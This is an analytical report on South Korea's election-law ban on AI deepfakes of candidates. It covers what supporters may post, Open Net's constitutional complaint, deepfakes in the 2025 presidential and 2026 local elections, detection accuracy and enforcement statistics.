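It is a crime for a supporter to clone a candidate's voice, make it read out one of the candidate's real promises and post the clip with a message of support 60 days before the vote. The commission gave nearly the same example in a notice of 23 April 2025, which 김 reported in 한국법률일보. The commission warned that voters who post such audio or images of a candidate they support could face prosecution, just like people who make deepfakes to argue that a candidate should lose.

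The clip is still forbidden even if the promise is real, the candidate likes it, or it has a label, including one that an AI company has added under the AI Basic Act. A commission official told Korea JoongAng Daily that supporters often ask why the commission is interfering with posts they made simply as fans. Some politicians consider it unrealistic to police what supporters make on their own initiative.

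The supporter can generally post the same clip legally 100 days before the vote if it carries the required label and contains no falsehoods. The supporter must also be someone who may campaign, which excludes people under 18 and most civil servants. If the cloned voice announces a promise the candidate never made, the supporter could face a false-information charge even with the label. The clip must also come down about ten days later, before the ban begins.

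The rules also depend on where a clip is shown. People who are allowed to campaign can do so online at any time, but separate limits on campaign displays and printed material start 120 days before the vote. The supporter might break those limits by showing the clip on a street screen, even though it was legal on social media.

The ban does not cover obvious cartoons because nobody would mistake them for recordings. An AI drawing of a candidate as a superhero should therefore be allowed. The commission's April 2025 notice mentioned the trend for profile pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, as a sign of how easy AI images had become to make, but it did not declare such pictures illegal in themselves.

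Adding a candidate's voice to a cartoon can bring it under the ban. The commission looks at the words, the supposed setting and audience, and the character's appearance. It applies the ban if viewers could mistake the situation for a real one, even when the voice is genuine. A cartoon of a candidate fighting a dragon would probably be allowed, but a simple animated portrait over what sounds like a leaked phone call might not be. A cartoon that falls outside the ban can still break the rules on false information or defamation.

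Somebody else made the fourth clip, but a voter who shares it during the final 90 days to help or harm a candidate is distributing a deepfake and faces the same penalty as its maker. The casebook also includes a 2013 Daejeon High Court judgment against a person who retweeted a false claim that a candidate had paid for sex. That case concerned false information and long predated the deepfake ban, but it shows that a court can hold people responsible for sharing a post they did not write.

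Neither the article nor the commission's guidance on deepfakes directly covers someone who shares a deepfake believing it is real. An honest mistake should be a defence, as it probably is with sexual deepfakes. But it may be hard to prove what the person believed, and the ban applies to clips that are easy to mistake for real ones. Someone who shares a clip only to warn others that it is fake is probably not campaigning.

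### The constitutional challenge

On 1 October 2025, Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. In *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), the group objects that the ban applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown has agreed or the clip carries a label.

Its examples include a reconstruction of a real event for which no footage survives, a video that explains a candidate's policies and a campaign image in which AI has only improved the weather. It also mentions voters who fear retaliation and want to speak through an invented face. Open Net adds satire and parody to the list. That complaint is only partly convincing. Obviously unreal satire is already legal, but satire often works by looking real for a few seconds, and the commission's "slight possibility"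 test allows little satire of that kind.

The penalties strengthen Open Net's case. Posting a truthful, labelled deepfake in the last 90 days before an election carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of at least 10 million won. The maximum prison term is the same for writing a lie about a candidate in order to defeat them, but the minimum fine is 5 million won. It is hard to see why the minimum should be higher for the truthful clip.

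Open Net also argues that the false-information offence was enough, and that the commission itself had said it could cover deepfakes containing falsehoods. This is not entirely true, because a test of falsehood works poorly when the deception lies in the recording itself. Article 250 already covered false claims about who supports a candidate, but Yoon may well have wanted his own party's candidates to win, so the message of the fake endorsement videos of 2022 was arguably true even though he never recorded them.

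Another argument for a blanket rule is that it can be applied quickly. If a damaging clip appears three days before a vote, there may not be time to establish whether its claims are false. The commission can decide much faster whether the clip is realistic, AI-made and part of a campaign. Labels are not a full substitute for the rule because they are easy to remove.

Schuldt opposes blanket bans but accepts that they are more practical than laws that require proof of likely harm. Singapore had secured no convictions under its 2019 law on online falsehoods by October 2024, and Schuldt suggests that this may be partly because harm is hard to prove. Schuldt mainly fears that governments will become arbiters of truth once they stop separating harmful from harmless content. The Korean ban gives officials grounds to remove many harmless posts, but they don't have to judge whether a political claim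 is true, and the power to do that is arguably more dangerous.

These arguments justify banning realistic clips of candidates saying or doing things they never said or did, but they are much weaker grounds for banning AI-improved weather or an invented narrator. The bill that Singapore's government introduced in September 2024 covered only online election advertising that realistically showed a candidate saying or doing something that had not happened. It exempted private messages and authorised news organisations, and its maximum prison term was 12 months. Open Net was therefore wrong to call any such blanket rule unprecedented, but the comparison supports its larger point that South Korea could protect voters with a narrower ban.

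The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 82-8, the deepfake ban, by early December 2026. On 26 November it struck down a former version of Article 93(1), which prohibited people from distributing documents to influence an election during the 180 days before the vote (홍, 2026, *헌재, '선거 전 180일 문서 배부·살포 금지' 구 공직선거법 위헌 결정*). The decision does not directly affect the current version of Article 93(1), which starts 120 days before a vote, according to 세계일보.

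The decision may still encourage Open Net, because the court found that the old rule restricted political expression too heavily. Open Net's complaint relies on the same principle and cites 2022 and 2023 rulings in which the court held that political expression should generally be free and prohibited only as an exception. The government's side can argue, more strongly than it could in the case of documents, that a voter who cannot use a deepfake can still make the same argument in text, a drawing or an ordinary video.

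## How were deepfakes used in the 2025 election, and has enforcement worked?

The 2025 election was the first presidential race under the 90-day ban. It came early, on 3 June, because the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office over his December 2024 declaration of martial law. Lee led the polls, and people repeatedly posted hostile deepfakes of him.

### Who the fakes were about

The clip most clearly meant to deceive showed Lee shouting abuse at his wife. A clip like that only works if viewers believe it's real. Officials received a report about it in April 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. It's unclear how many people saw it. In May, The Asia Business Daily's *Cleverly edited deepfakes spread as memes* mentioned an "attempt" to distribute deepfakes relating to Lee's wife. If that was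 the same video, it may hardly have circulated.

*Online disinformation rampant ahead of South Korea election* (Yoda, 2025) describes another video, widely shared on TikTok, that showed Lee in jail in a clown costume, grinning wickedly. This was plainly satire. It portrayed Lee as a criminal and a joke, and that message didn't depend on viewers believing the scene was real.

Images of candidates in prison uniform are harder to classify. Lee was on trial at the time in cases unrelated to deepfakes, so a realistic picture of him behind bars could have persuaded a hurried viewer that he was already in custody. Many others would have read it as a statement that he belonged there. The National Election Commission treated the images as possible crimes.

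Deepfakes also targeted conservatives. Choi (2025) reports in *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* that a video in which Yoon seems to pull a wig off Han Dong-hoon, a contender for the People Power Party's nomination, had nearly 1.4 million views by mid-April. That video, too, looks like mockery. Choi lists Ahn Cheol-soo, another conservative contender, among the targets. Choi also notes that free tools could produce a realistic campaign deepfake in under two minutes. Kim Moon-soo, who became the party's candidate, appeared in some of the material the commission later sent to investigators.

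In February 2025, before the election was called, Yoon's office asked police to investigate two YouTube channel operators over a deepfake video of him and his wife, Kim Keon Hee. One had allegedly shown it at a rally in Gwangju that called for his removal, and the other had allegedly posted it several times, according to The Korea Times' *Presidential office files complaint against YouTubers over deepfake video of Yoon*. The office relied on the sexual crimes act, which applies all year round and does not require a campaign purpose.

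Some of the most damaging clips were made without AI. A ten-second loop cut from a recording of Lee swearing at a relative got millions of views on TikTok. An old video of Kim Moon-soo weeping over a pastor's arrest resurfaced, and his campaign called it fake news. Misleading edits made without AI fall outside the 90-day ban, even though they can reach more people than any of these deepfakes.

### The complaint by Lee's campaign

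Lee's campaign warned people in early April to stop spreading deepfakes and other false information about him. On 15 April it said it would file a police complaint alleging defamation and breaches of election law, and it did so in Seoul the next day.

By 21 April the campaign had complained about 17 people in nine cases. The Seoul police's cyber unit was investigating 14 of them, in six cases, over deepfakes, and another unit was handling the other three, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Investigating 14 People for Distributing Lee Jae Myung Deepfake Videos*.

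Yoda reported that the list included the makers of the clown video and conservative YouTubers who had spread it. Their inclusion weakens the campaign's case, because the ban applies only to clips that are difficult to distinguish from reality. A presidential candidate who reports a clown video to the police also invites the suspicion that he objects to ridicule as much as to deception. The campaign could still argue that the video was defamatory, even if nobody mistook it for real footage.

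No outcome for the 14 suspects appears to have been reported. *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (최, 2026) reports that police nationwide investigated 26 people over deepfakes in the 2025 election and sent three of them to prosecutors. If all 14 suspects are among the 26, at least 11 of them were not sent to prosecutors on deepfake charges, although police may have pursued some for defamation.

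### Detection and the first referral

The commission's staff look for suspect posts by eye and check them with software. A detection model that the Interior Ministry and the National Forensic Service finished in April helped them during the 2025 campaign. Its developers trained it on about 2.31 million video and audio samples. It estimates how likely each file is to be synthetic and how that likelihood changes from moment to moment, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025). The forensic service also used the model on evidence from 13 police cases about presidential candidates.

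The ministry says the model helped remove more than 10,000 posts during the election. It did not say how many of those posts staff would have found without the model.

On 29 May, five days before the vote, the commission made its first referral under the 90-day ban, a criminal complaint against three YouTube channel operators. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, they were accused of posting images of candidates in prison uniform 35 times on online message boards. They also allegedly released ten videos on channels with large numbers of subscribers, in which AI-generated newsreaders presented items designed to help or hurt particular candidates.

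The newsreader videos are arguably the more serious problem. They faked a news source, so they didn't need to fake a candidate's face. A viewer who distrusts a partisan YouTuber may believe the same claim from what looks like a news bulletin. That is a good reason for the ban to cover invented people as well as candidates.

The referral came too late to do much about the 2025 campaign. It may have deterred others, but five days left little time for word to spread. Police later sent three people to prosecutors over deepfakes in that election. The referral also involved three people, but police have not said whether they were the same ones.

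### What the deletion requests measure

The commission made 388 deletion requests over deepfakes in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, a 27-fold increase in 14 months. For the local elections of June 2026, it had made 8,832 by 20 May and 10,319 by 27 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. At more than 200 new requests a day, the total almost certainly passed the 2025 figure before the vote on 3 June. No final count for 2026 appears to have been published.

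Much of the increase in 2025 was probably real, because the tools had become cheaper and better. But the commission also had another year of practice and new software, and a presidential race attracts more attention than any single parliamentary seat. It is also hard to compare 2025 with 2026, because the early presidential election left only about two months to campaign, whereas the 2026 ban ran for its full 90 days and applied to thousands of local candidates.

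The number of deletion requests is also a poor measure of harm. Each request covers one post, so 35 postings of a few prison pictures could produce 35 requests, while one video with 1.4 million views would produce only one. The count includes fan tributes as well as smears, and it leaves out posts the commission never found. A request also doesn't mean a court has found a crime.

Deepfakes are a small part of the commission's online work. It detected 251,379 illegal posts across the two elections of 2022 and those of 2024 and 2025, according to figures obtained by People Power Party lawmaker Jung Hee-yong and reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. About 70% broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Deepfakes made up 10,898, or 4%, although the ban on deepfakes did not exist in 2022.

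Jung's figures also show that domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete an illegal post, while foreign platforms took 13.6 days. At that average speed, a post that the commission reports to a foreign platform in the last two weeks of a campaign is likely to stay up until voting is nearly over or past. More than 11,000 posts were still online when the figures came out, most of them on Facebook and Instagram. The figures cover all illegal posts, so deepfakes may come down faster or slower, but nothing suggests that foreign platforms treat them differently.

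No published study appears to have tested whether deepfakes changed anyone's vote in 2025. Bae Sang-hoon, a professor of police administration, told Choi that deepfakes could sway people with no strong party loyalty and leave lasting negative impressions. His prediction is plausible, but he made it seven weeks before the vote. Lee was a main target and still won by more than eight percentage points, though deepfakes may have cost him some votes, or gained him some from people who disliked the attacks. Finding out would take an experiment, or a survey that followed the same voters through the campaign and recorded what they had seen.

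### Four "firsts" under three rules

News reports have called several different events the first enforcement of the deepfake rules. These claims are mostly consistent because they concern different provisions.

| Date | What happened | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | The commission refers three YouTube channel operators | 90-day ban |
| 22 December 2025 | The commission announces fines of 5 million won each for two people | Duty to label deepfakes before the 90 days begin |
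| 9 February 2026 | The commission refers a would-be candidate in Ulsan | Heavier false-information offence for unlabelled deepfakes |
| 3 December 2026 | A court in Ulsan announces a fine of 2 million won | The same false-information offence |

The December 2025 fines came from the commission's branch in a small city in North Gyeongsang Province. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) called them the first enforcement of the 2023 rules. They were the first reported fines, but the commission had already referred the YouTubers almost seven months earlier. The two people paid half the maximum fine for a missing label. Their case concerned the local elections, which were more than five months away.

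The Ulsan case began with a video made to look like a news report. It falsely claimed that the American magazine TIME had chosen someone who hoped to head a city district as the right leader for it. AI generated the newsreader's face and voice. The February referral was against a preliminary candidate from Lee's own Democratic Party, who withdrew two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily described it as the first complaint to police since the deepfake rules began, but there had been an earlier referral in May 2025. The Ulsan referral was the first under the heavier false-information offence.

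In December 2026 the Ulsan District Court convicted a person in their fifties over a video with the same TIME story, 세계일보 reported. The fine was 2 million won, far below the maximum of 50 million. A fine like this may matter more to a politician than its size suggests, because South Korean election law bars anyone fined 1 million won or more for an election offence from standing for office for five years after the fine becomes final.

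The case was also unusually easy because the defendant had promoted themselves with a claim that anyone could check with TIME. Investigators have much less to work with when an anonymous account attacks a candidate two days before the vote.

In the 2026 local elections, police investigated 87 people over deepfakes and sent 26 of them (30%) to prosecutors, 최 reported. That share was up from 12% in 2025 and close to the 32% for election crimes of all kinds in 2026. Police may have become better at building these cases, or they may have received clearer ones. Of the 32 deepfake cases they had opened by election day, 16 involved altered video, 15 altered images and one an altered voice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Voice clips may be rare, or they may be undercounted because they are easy to share privately and hard to recognise.

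No conviction under the 90-day ban itself appears to have been reported. The deadline for charging most offences in the 2026 elections was 3 December, so any convictions from those elections will have to come from cases prosecutors had brought by then.

### What the commission can't see, and what it gets wrong

An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission struggles to identify deepfakes in closed spaces such as group chats on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. A fake from a relative or an old classmate may also be more persuasive than one from a stranger on TikTok. Reading everyone's messages would do more harm than the deepfakes, so the commission will probably keep relying on people in those chats to report what they receive.

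Detection software makes mistakes too. The ministry's model was right about 92% of the time in tests, according to Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*. Suppose staff check 1,000 suspicious clips, of which 100 are deepfakes, and the model is wrong 8% of the time for both real and fake clips. It would catch 92 of the deepfakes and wrongly flag 72 of the real clips, so 44% of its warnings would be false. The commission therefore needs people to check the results. They also have to decide whether a clip counts as campaigning and whether a voter could mistake it for reality, which detection software can't determine.

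Even when a deepfake is correctly detected, deleting it may protect few voters. In May 2026, thousands of people saw an image of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, the leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party and a candidate for parliament, before it turned out to be AI-generated. It showed the man from behind, in a party jacket, walking through a market with his shopping. Cho's campaign said it had not made the picture. The picture may have made Cho look down-to-earth, but it hardly seems a threat to the election. Cases like this make the supporters who accuse the commission of interfering more credible, and they take up time that its staff could spend on fake news bulletins.

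The Supreme Court has found that one of the election commission's deletion orders went too far, though the case did not involve deepfakes. In April 2020, two days before a general election, the commission's Daejeon branch told the operator of Womad, an online community for women, to remove three posts that insulted men. It relied on Article 110(2) of the election act, which forbids disparaging a region or gender in connection with a candidate or party while campaigning. Two lower courts upheld the order, but on 11 December 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the decision and sent the case back to the Daejeon High Court.

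The court found that two of the posts were not campaigning. One attacked the media for singling out two women among many candidates with criminal records, and the other condemned a man who had thrown a stone at a campaign worker. The third urged people to vote against a party, but its insults to men were not directly about that party or its candidates.

Open Net, which is also challenging the deepfake ban, led the case and welcomed the ruling as a check on the commission in *Victory for Free Speech* (2026). The ruling does not directly weaken the deepfake ban, because the requirement that an insult be about a candidate comes from Article 110(2). But the court also judged each post's purpose from its content and context, and the deepfake ban applies only to campaigning. Someone whose satirical or admiring clip is removed could use the same reasoning to argue that it was not campaigning.

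That argument would be of little use during an election. The operator of Womad won at the Supreme Court more than five years after the vote the posts were about. The commission has to act within days for its requests to protect voters, and a person whose lawful clip it removes in the final week can't regain the lost audience.
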